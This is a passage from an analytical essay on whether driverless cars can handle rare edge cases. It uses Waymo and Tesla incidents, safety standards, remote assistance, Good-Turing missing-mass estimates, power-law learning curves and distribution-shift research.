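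The weak version is that some cases will always go unhandled, but their rate will fall fast enough for the cars to be safe. This could be true even if an open world keeps producing new cases forever, as in the example of the fleet whose backlog settles at 11. The strong version could be true and the weak one still false, since a model may recognise a falling mattress and still sometimes brake too late.

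Elon Musk has expressed something like the weak version as a mileage target. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes him as writing that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". Tesla's customers have since passed that total, and Carscoops saw no sign that their cars would soon drive unsupervised. In June, though, Elluswamy said that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin, Houston and Dallas with nobody inside to supervise them. A mileage target is a poor test because most of the miles are ordinary and the total doesn't measure how often the cars fail.

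The rate at which failures fall as data grow would be more informative. To cut failures a hundredfold, a developer needs 10,000 times as much data if failures are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If they are inversely proportional to its tenth root, the developer needs 10^20 times as much, which is impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the tenth root, based on results from language models, and Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) concludes that more data is "necessary, but not sufficient". Their calculation is a good argument against collecting more of the same data, but it applies less to developers who deliberately seek out rare cases, as both Tesla and Mobileye do.

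### Does someone have to think of the case first?

All four mechanisms seem to require that a person or system has already encountered or imagined the case. A fleet has to pass a falling mattress, people have to post pictures of one, or an engineer has to simulate one. Meteor automates part of this process, but it starts from failures in recorded data. Reasoning depends least on the case having come up before, although the model still has to have learned what mattresses and straps are.

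Supporters can reply that novel scenes are mostly recombinations of familiar parts. The mattress scene combines a truck, a loose load, a large soft object and the traffic behind, all of which are common somewhere in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that the long tail is "huge, but it is enumerable" with tools that can describe scenes in words. Even their example of an aeroplane on the road is easy to name and search for.

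This reply is convincing when the right response follows easily from the parts. For example, any large object that may land in the lane is a reason to drop back. Koopman's stop signs are harder because the right response depends on how the parts are arranged. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that earlier driving models struggle with such combinations when they reason in an unstructured way or not at all. The reply fails for new conventions. If a city introduces an unfamiliar road marking next year, a system may not be able to learn what it means from rearranged older data, and the developer will have to supply the rule.

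Mobileye also excludes "black swan" events from its own method, Meteor. These are combinations of rare conditions so unlikely to recur that developers cannot realistically train for them. A car that meets one will need some other way to stay safe.

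## The view that the tail can be contained without being learned

A driverless car can stop in front of a strange object without knowing what it is. Many safety engineers therefore argue that a system can leave rare cases unlearned if it works in a restricted setting, notices when something is wrong, and falls back on an action that is safe whatever the cause. On this view, open worlds keep producing new cases, as Gigerenzer claims, but not every new case has to cause harm.

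Robotaxi companies rely on this approach even when they also expect larger models to shrink the tail. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven American developers, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven use remote staff to help their vehicles, and none would disclose how often. Koopman sees this reliance on people as the industry's tacit admission that it cannot train for every edge case.

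### Restricting where and when a car drives

An operator can enforce the operational design domain with maps that determine which roads a car may use and weather monitoring that can halt the service. Waymo used both after one of its empty cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and was swept into a creek. As a first remedy, Waymo barred its cars that same day from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to the recall notice it filed with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

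This did not require the car to learn anything about water, which took longer. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the city's service reopened to passengers five months after the accident, with software that Waymo says is better at detecting floods.

Restrictions reduce an operator's business, so safety is not the only consideration in setting them. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while its school buses were operating. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a district spokesperson who said the company refused. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars pass safely through thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. Accepting the restriction could have prevented later violations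 without retraining, but Waymo would have lost business during those hours.

Such restrictions fit Gigerenzer's prediction for driverless cars. Waymo makes a car's world more stable by choosing the streets and weather it drives in, but that world is still open. Austin's school buses, for example, were always within those limits.

### What the safety standards ask for

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed brake sensor. But a driverless car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from incomplete requirements or the system's technical limits. If low sun can blind a car's camera, for example, that is a technical limit, and low sun is the "triggering condition" that turns it into dangerous behaviour.

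ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. These examples illustrate the four combinations:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a school bus in tests | Engineers know that low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested Halloween costumes, but the car treats people wearing them as pedestrians | Nobody has noticed that the car misses people in yellow clothing |

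Developers deal with known hazards by improving the car or by excluding the conditions that cause them from its operating domain. They search for unknown hazards through testing and deal with the ones they find in the same way. They continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Nobody can count the hazards that are still unknown, so developers have to infer the remaining risk from evidence such as how often testing still turns up new problems.

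UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It includes long lists of prompts to make developers consider unusual conditions. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 21448 assumes a developer can reduce risk to an acceptable level before release. UL 4600 allows considerable uncertainty at release, but requires the developer to keep measuring safety on the road and act on the results.

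For example, a safety case might claim that the car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop sign extended. The developer could then count how often cars set off too early. Even one early start would be evidence against the claim, whether or not it caused a crash. A weakness of UL 4600 is that it lets the developer who writes the safety case define "safe".

### Pulling over and asking for help

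A car that cannot safely continue performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, usually by pulling over, though it may stop in its lane if conditions allow. The driverless truck company Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if remote staff never respond. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a truck pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses contact with staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

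A stopped car still has to finish its trip, so it may ask remote assistants how to resume, but it continues to do the driving itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter adds that the car usually works out what to do before an assistant answers. Tesla allows more direct control, and its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

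Koopman thinks remote assistance can make edge cases manageable, but only if four conditions hold:

1. The car knows when to ask. This is difficult because learned models tend to be overconfident about edge cases.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including what led up to it. A person on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
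3. The assistant has enough time and authority to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The company keeps the assistant's own dangerous mistakes rare, because the car often cannot correct them.

Containment requires all four conditions to hold. If each held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81 per cent.

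Companies have put most of their visible effort into training and supervising the assistants. Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request before handling it, and they requalify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's guidelines.

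### The school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining a case in which remote assistance failed. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop signs extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

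The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car drove past the bus while the signs were still out. Five non-Waymo vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied, but there were no crashes.

The car did send a request for help, and it was stationary, so the assistant had time to respond. The assistant also had enough authority, since a correct "yes" would have kept the car where it was. The failure was in either the assistant's understanding of the scene or their judgement. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not establish what the assistant could see. Traffic passing the bus might have suggested that it was not loading.

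Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely. Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and the typical one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter with a stationary bus.

The office makes a stronger argument against the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can check some advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But in Austin the car requested help interpreting the scene, which it would not have needed if it could reliably check the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

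In this case the car's initial response was safer than the help it received. Waymo could program its cars to stay put until they detect that the signs have folded back, whatever an assistant tells them. But a car that failed to detect this would block the road until someone moved it. Asking for help can also give a false sense of security, because the car's own software can make the same mistake. Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned cars that stopped for school buses and then set off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

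### When rain becomes a flood

An operational design domain works only if the car stays inside it. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot is responsible for keeping an aircraft out of extreme weather, while a driverless car has to enforce its own limits. Conditions may also exceed those limits without warning, for example when a downpour starts on a day with a sunny forecast.

On 20 May, a month after Waymo restricted its cars because of the San Antonio flood, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a warning. One empty Waymo car was stuck for about an hour, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. Waymo said official alerts are one of several inputs it uses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the company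 did not answer a question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car that day. By her account, it first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally it got stuck under a bridge, in the deeper of two lanes, while cars in the other lane were getting through. The journey, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. The car park incident is the most worrying because the fallback, pulling over, led the car into the danger it was meant to avoid.

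According to Waymo's recall notice, the car in San Antonio detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Detecting unfamiliar or dangerous conditions helps only if the car then responds correctly.

Waymo has since broadened its restrictions. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that after the Atlanta storm the company paused service in six southern cities because of flooding and forecasts of more rain. Pausing early is safer but also stops many trips that would have gone well, and Waymo does not always pause early enough. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November the company suspended service there after several cars had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

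### When stopping is dangerous

Pulling over can itself injure someone. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then moved to the side of the road with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Pulling over is safe in most situations, but the car could have detected the danger here only by correctly interpreting what had just happened.

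A car that stops because its software can't determine what to do can also endanger people without hitting them, for example by blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, though none definitively harmed anyone.

The danger grows when many cars stop at once. Human drivers react to a surprise in different ways, but cars with the same software tend to react alike. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman's warning that this makes a whole fleet fail in the same way, as when a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. Even if 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 handled such an event correctly, 20 cars would be in trouble.

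Remote assistance is weakest in the same situations. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds. With 70 assistants, the last cars wait two minutes for an assistant. Waymo can call in more staff, but an earthquake could also cut the connection to the cars. Koopman and Widen cite a group of robotaxis that got stranded when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network.

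### Hazards that nobody identified

Koopman and Widen argue that these incidents reveal a flaw in how the industry defines safety. Engineers typically list the hazards, reduce the risk from each, and call the vehicle safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. This works if the list is nearly complete. In an open world with a heavy-tailed distribution of hazards, much of the risk may come from hazards missing from the list.

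Suppose there are 10,000 unidentified hazards, each of which a car meets once in a billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles. A test of 10 million miles would reveal about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would reduce the total rate by only 1 per cent.

Lists of hazards also tend to focus on crashes, so they can miss the harm done by a car that stops in front of an ambulance. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints a vehicle must satisfy throughout its working life, including limits on patterns of harm. One constraint might be to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the car calculates that a collision is unlikely. Another might be to avoid any road where a robotaxi has just got stuck.

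Someone still has to think of each constraint, and both of these examples respond to problems that had already occurred. But one constraint can cover many causes. The rule about stuck robotaxis does not help the first car to arrive, but it applies equally to floods, wet concrete and street parades, and later cars can avoid them without identifying which one is present.

Defenders of current practice can reply that the standards already provide for surprises. ISO 21448 allows developers to keep improving a car after release, and UL 4600 requires them to monitor it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge both points but object that ISO 21448 still presumes the car is acceptably safe when it is released.

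The companies argue that remote staff are helpful but not essential to safety. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares these staff to air traffic controllers and notes that a Waymo car can refuse their guidance and remain in its safe state. This is a good defence when the car has stopped somewhere harmless and has detected that it needs help, but it does not cover a car that has stopped in rising water or one that accepts a wrong answer from remote staff about a school bus.

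Waymo also points to its low rate of serious crashes compared with human drivers. Koopman and Widen reply that a good average can conceal an unacceptable pattern. In their hypothetical example, driverless cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Waymo's crash rate also reflects the combined performance of its cars and remote staff. The company says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to, but treats the figures as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many difficult cases the cars have learned to handle and how many they still pass to a person.

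## How heavy the tail is and how fast data shrinks it

The three positions differ first on how much of the danger comes from types of situation that a fleet has never encountered, and on how quickly more driving reduces that danger. Two cars that fail equally often today can improve at very different rates with more driving.

### One failure rate, two tails

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and asks where it would be after a billion miles of testing. That distance is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The answer depends on how many types of surprise there are:

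- Suppose there are 100 types, and the car meets each of them once per 100 million miles. During the test it meets every type about ten times. With luck, the engineers fix them all.
- Suppose there are 100,000 types, and the car meets each of them once per 100 billion miles. It again meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different types, and 99 per cent of the types never appear. If the engineers fix everything they saw, the car improves from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

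Koopman calls this problem the heavy-tail ceiling. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warns that if the real world is like the case with 100,000 types, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also have to detect when it meets something unexpected. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be too expensive, even when all the evidence from known hazards suggests the car is ready.

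The numbers are hypothetical, and Koopman's slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The ceiling is also only a practical limit. With 100,000 equally rare types, each would appear about ten times in a trillion miles. At 29 million miles a day, Tesla's customers drive a billion miles in five weeks but would need about 94 years to drive a trillion.

A developer can tell which case applies long before the billionth mile by looking for repeats. After 50 million miles, the car has encountered about 50 surprises. If there are 100 types, about 12 pairs of those surprises should match, but if there are 100,000, the chance of even one match is only about 1 per cent.

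### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Alan Turing and Irving Good turned this idea into a formula in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events in the sample)

If a fleet logs 10,000 events and 400 types appear exactly once, the next event has about a 4 per cent chance of being a new type.

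This works because the next event is in almost the same position as an event removed at random from the log. The removed event's type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 400 events in 10,000. The next event therefore has about a 4 per cent chance of being a new type. In Koopman's case with 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of types seen only once, and the formula would give the correct estimate that 99 per cent of future surprises will be new.

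The missing mass is not a failure rate, because a car may handle a new type of situation correctly. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into two parts. Let B be the probability of meeting a situation with too few examples in the data. Then

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered situations + B × accuracy on the rest

If B is 10 per cent, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time in well-covered situations and 60 per cent of the time in the rest is right 95.1 per cent of the time overall. A developer can raise that figure by collecting data, which lowers B, or by building a model that is more accurate in unfamiliar situations.

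*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error for every possible distribution. The Good-Turing estimate works for heavy-tailed distributions that roughly follow a power law, but it fails for some light-tailed ones. A large relative error matters less for safety when the tail is light, because the missing mass soon becomes small anyway.

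A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop after a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper limit that allows for this. Their method works like a gambler who bets that the missing mass is below, say, 10 per cent. The gambler loses money whenever a new type of failure appears and wins a little whenever one does not. While the missing mass is above 10 per cent, the odds are against the gambler, whose money is unlikely ever to grow twentyfold. If it does, the developer can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the missing mass is below 10 per cent.

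The researchers tried this on recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. They used an AI model to identify the failures, then grouped the descriptions of those failures into 538 categories. The chance that the next session would produce a new category of failure started at about 15 per cent and slowly fell below 10 per cent. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10 per cent.

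At the start every failure is new, so 15 per cent is also the overall failure rate. When the chance of a new category has fallen to 10 per cent, about two in three failures are still of a type nobody has seen. The real tail may be longer, because the experiment drew repeatedly from fewer than 5,000 sessions and could not produce more than 538 categories.

### How fast the missing mass falls

If there are m equally common types, the missing mass after n events is about e^(−n/m), which falls very fast once n exceeds m. Both of Koopman's cases are of this kind, with m = 100 and m = 100,000. In a more realistic tail, some rare types are much rarer than others. Suppose that the k-th most common type has probability

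p_k = C × k^(−a)

where C is a constant and a is greater than 1, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to infinity. The rate at which data reduces the missing mass then follows in four steps:

1. Among n events, the expected number of type k is n × p_k. Types for which this is well above 1 have probably appeared, and types for which it is well below 1 probably have not.
2. The boundary lies at the type K for which n × C × K^(−a) = 1, so K = (Cn)^(1/a).
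3. The missing mass is roughly the total probability of all the types beyond K, which is about C × K^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1).
4. Substituting K from step 2 makes the missing mass proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

The result is very sensitive to a:

| a | Missing mass falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−0.50) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
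| 1.2 | n^(−0.17) | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

At a = 2, the hundred most common types account for over 99 per cent of events. At a = 1.1, they account for about 40 per cent, and the types beyond the first million make up nearly a quarter.

Searching deliberately for rare events helps more with learning known types than with discovering unknown ones. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, a developer who makes a known type a hundred times more common in the training data may need only a ten-thousandth as many training steps. A filter that makes the fleet a hundred times more efficient at finding unknown types is equivalent to a hundred times as much data, which at a = 1.1 reduces the missing mass by only about a third.

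### From unseen types to learning curves

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the same rate while trying to explain why larger data sets improve neural networks so regularly. He analysed a very simple learner that memorizes the correct answer for every type of item it has seen and fails on every new one. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the expected missing mass:

expected error = sum over all types k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

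Hutter also shows that infinitely many types do not by themselves make progress slow. If the probabilities fall exponentially from one type to the next, the error falls as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. The rate of progress depends on the total probability of the rarest edge cases, even if Koopman is right that there are infinitely many for practical purposes.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a neural network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, rather than only memorizing examples. In this model, the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and learns each one only after seeing enough examples that require it. If the frequencies of use follow a power law with exponent a, the error again falls as n^(−(1 − 1/a)), where n is the number of training examples.

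Researchers trained a network on an artificial task of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent a = 1.4. The network learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average error fell smoothly. Average error can therefore fall smoothly while the network still fails completely on the rarest subtasks.

Michaud and colleagues also found that the error of a family of language models fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. In their theory this corresponds to a = 1.083, and halving the remaining error with data alone would take more than 8,000 times as much data. The tenth-root rule that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use for driving corresponds to a = 1.11. Both values of a ultimately come from text. Waymo's driving models also improve as a power law, but that result relates average error to computing power, so it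 does not provide a value of a for rare situations.

These figures may be too pessimistic for driving. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly error falls with further training. One skill can also cover many situations, as when a mattress, a ladder and a sofa call for the same response, so the tail of necessary skills may be much lighter than the tail of situations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends the theory in this direction by combining power-law frequencies with data built from smaller parts.

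### When new types keep appearing

All these calculations assume that the probabilities never change. Li and colleagues prove that the missing mass can then only fall, eventually approaching zero. Their method also allows for differences between testing and use, but only if the developer knows exactly what they are. Gigerenzer's objection concerns changes that nobody knows about in advance.

A simple illustration shows what such changes would do. Suppose that every year a share r of the probability moves to types of situation that did not exist before, and that each new type takes T years to learn. At any moment the car has not yet learned the types that appeared during the last T years, so

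unseen mass ≈ r × T

If r is 2 per cent a year and T is half a year, the unseen mass settles near 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured r for any city or hospital.

A larger archive of past driving cannot lower this floor, because the new types had not yet appeared when it was recorded. At a = 2, a hundred times as much old data would reduce the missing mass from old types tenfold but leave the 1 per cent from new types unchanged. Learning twice as fast would halve the floor. A model that handles some new types correctly the first time they occur would also lower it, because T is zero for those types.

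T is the time the fleet takes to encounter a new type of situation plus the time engineers take to notice the problem, fix it and release the update. If a new type appears once per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a day needs about 100 days to encounter it, while Tesla's customers need three or four days. A large fleet therefore still has an advantage in a changing world, but the advantage comes from its daily mileage rather than its total mileage.

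The engineering part of T may be harder to shorten. Koopman warns that retraining does not always fix the problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a model is easier to build, but if it learns the wrong behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which data would correct it.

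### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

Developers have to find failures and also show that few enough remain. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

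The reasoning is short. If p is the chance of a death per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

and 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than 12 years. Waymo's nearly 200 million miles would fall short even if they had included no deaths at all.

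Demonstrating an improvement takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement, but objects that the statistical approximation behind such figures is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to collect it.

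Their calculation counts all deaths, whatever the cause, so the shape of the tail does not affect it, and both of Koopman's cars would need the same number of miles. The shape matters once the test reveals a failure and the developer fixes it. Fixing one type of surprise removes 1 per cent of the danger if there are 100 equally common types, but only 0.001 per cent if there are 100,000. Either way, the fix changes the software, so strictly speaking the count of miles should start again.

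In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, Koopman (2025) raises this objection and points out that any change in the environment can also make earlier miles irrelevant. Another participant agrees that assuming nothing changes is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If the miles are too few to support a safety claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

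Simulation can reduce the amount of testing. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the industrial safety assessor DNV, describes a method that first searches for the conditions under which a system fails and then tests those conditions more often than they occur in normal use. To correct for this, it gives each result less weight, so a failure in a scenario that is a hundred times more common in the tests than on the road counts as a hundredth of a failure. In DNV's example of one car following another, the dangerous region depends on distance and speed, and somebody has to choose those variables first. The method can therefore measure a rare but known danger with fewer tests, but it cannot reveal one that depends on something missing from the simulator.

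### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a value of *a* for the types of situation that cars encounter on the road or doctors encounter in hospitals, so we don't know which row of the table above applies to either field. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found a power law in real driving, but it describes random variation in how human drivers and automated vehicles behave, not how many types of situation there are.

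*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a way to measure how many types of situation a set of recorded test drives covers. The method sorts short segments of driving by features such as whether there is oncoming traffic or a pedestrian. With n independent yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible classes, so three features give eight classes and twenty give over a million. In the paper's small example, the recordings contain a single segment, which covers one of eight possible classes, or 12.5 per cent. If a developer added another feature, the same segment would cover one class in 16, or about 6 per cent. How long the tail looks therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the same driving.

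*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a data set needs before a developer can be confident that it contains every category above a chosen frequency. For a single category with frequency p, the answer is again about 3/p at 95 per cent confidence, or 30,000 scenarios for a category that makes up one in 10,000. This standard is useful for common categories, but it does not measure the combined probability of the rarer ones, which account for all the danger in Koopman's case with 100,000 types.

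The one example from medicine is small. Pal and colleagues grouped 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and about 95 per cent of the admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. They found the same percentage in data from wearable motion sensors and took the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of learned systems. This evidence is weak because they chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and because 275 admissions are far too few to provide five examples of most diagnoses. In another set of sensor data, the share of poorly covered situations grew as they refined 14 types of activity into 44 and then 78 types of situation.

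### What counts as a new type

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how broadly types are defined. It is 100 per cent if every recording counts as its own type, because each type then appears exactly once, and it soon drops to zero if every object in the road counts as "an obstacle". Neither number helps a developer decide whether to release a car.

Li and colleagues suggest the more useful rule of counting a failure as new only if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. A mattress and a sofa are then the same type if the same fix handles both. A stop sign in the ground and one in a worker's hand are different types because the car has to respond differently.

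Under this rule, the length of the tail depends on the model as well as the world. Mattresses, ladders and sofas are three types for a car that has to learn each object separately, but one type for a car that has learned a general category for loose loads. Supporters of broad pretraining can therefore accept Koopman's description of the world and still reject his ceiling, if their models merge types that a narrow model treats as separate. A practical drawback is that engineers have to know what a fix will prevent before they can apply the rule, and the trouble with school buses suggests that they sometimes do not.

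### Rare and severe

Even a perfect count of types would not show how much harm each type does. A 4 per cent chance of something new is tolerable if the car responds by stopping for a minute in a quiet street, but not if it hits someone. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of each poorly covered situation by a weight for its consequences. In their motion-sensor example, a fall has five times the weight of walking.

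A developer could apply such weights to the Good-Turing estimate by adding up the harm from the one-off events instead of counting them, but the result would be unstable. Suppose that 399 of the 400 one-off events each blocked a lane, with a harm of 1, and that the other killed someone, with a harm of 10,000. The estimated harm from new types is then about 1.04 per event. If the log had contained another blocked lane instead of the death, the estimate would be 0.04. One event therefore changes the estimate 26-fold, and the developer could not tell from the log that this might happen.

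Li and colleagues regard this as a limit of any method based on sampling. If an event too rare to appear in any realistic test could cause unlimited harm, testing cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm. But a single car can do only limited harm, and a developer can reduce that harm without knowing its cause. For instance, keeping a car to 25 miles an hour makes most collisions less severe, including types that no fleet has recorded.

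## Whether pretrained models go beyond their data or only cover more

A model that treats every loose load alike could escape Koopman's ceiling, because it could apply one lesson to many types of situation. Supporters of broad pretraining expect larger models to learn more such lessons. But a pretrained model can also succeed on a rare case because its training data contained something very similar. A model that succeeds only this way will fail on cases with no close match on the web, whereas one that has learned to generalize may handle some new cases the first time they occur.

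An ordinary test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the model gives the right answer either way. Researchers have therefore removed selected data and retrained the model, or built tests unlike anything in its training data. They have mostly used image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times.

### What happened to accuracy after a shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in real use. One contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, and the model has to name the species. On a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight, the model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from cameras it was trained on, and 31.0 on photographs from unfamiliar cameras with different angles, lighting and vegetation.

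A lower score after a shift could mean that the new images are harder. The researchers checked this with photographs of wheat fields. A model that had never trained on images from the test countries scored 49.6 per cent at finding wheat heads. When they replaced some of its training images with images from those countries, it scored 63.3 per cent on the same test, so harder images alone do not explain the lower score.

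Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to cope with shifts. On the camera-trap data, one method raised the score by about 2 points and the others lowered it by about 7 and 16. *WILDS* overstates how often shifts do harm, because the researchers selected data sets with large drops. They left out a driving data set in which a change of location did not appreciably harm object recognition.

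Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the drop is often predictable. They trained many kinds of model on the same data and compared each one's accuracy on an ordinary test with its accuracy after a shift. One comparison used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers built by imitating the original procedure. With both axes rescaled, a straight line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation across 219 models. In similar experiments on smaller images, more training data of the same kind raised a model's accuracy on both tests but kept it on the same line. The pattern did not hold for some shifts, including tissue slides from a new hospital.

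So a better model usually did better after a shift too, but it still lost the usual amount of accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, looking for ways to reduce that loss. Most techniques did not help with shifts in real photographs. Larger and more diverse training data helped in several cases, but most of the loss remained.

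### CLIP and effective robustness

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and chooses the closest. This is called *zero-shot* classification, because the model has not trained on labelled examples for the test. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75 per cent.

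Researchers measure this advantage as *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the trend line predicts

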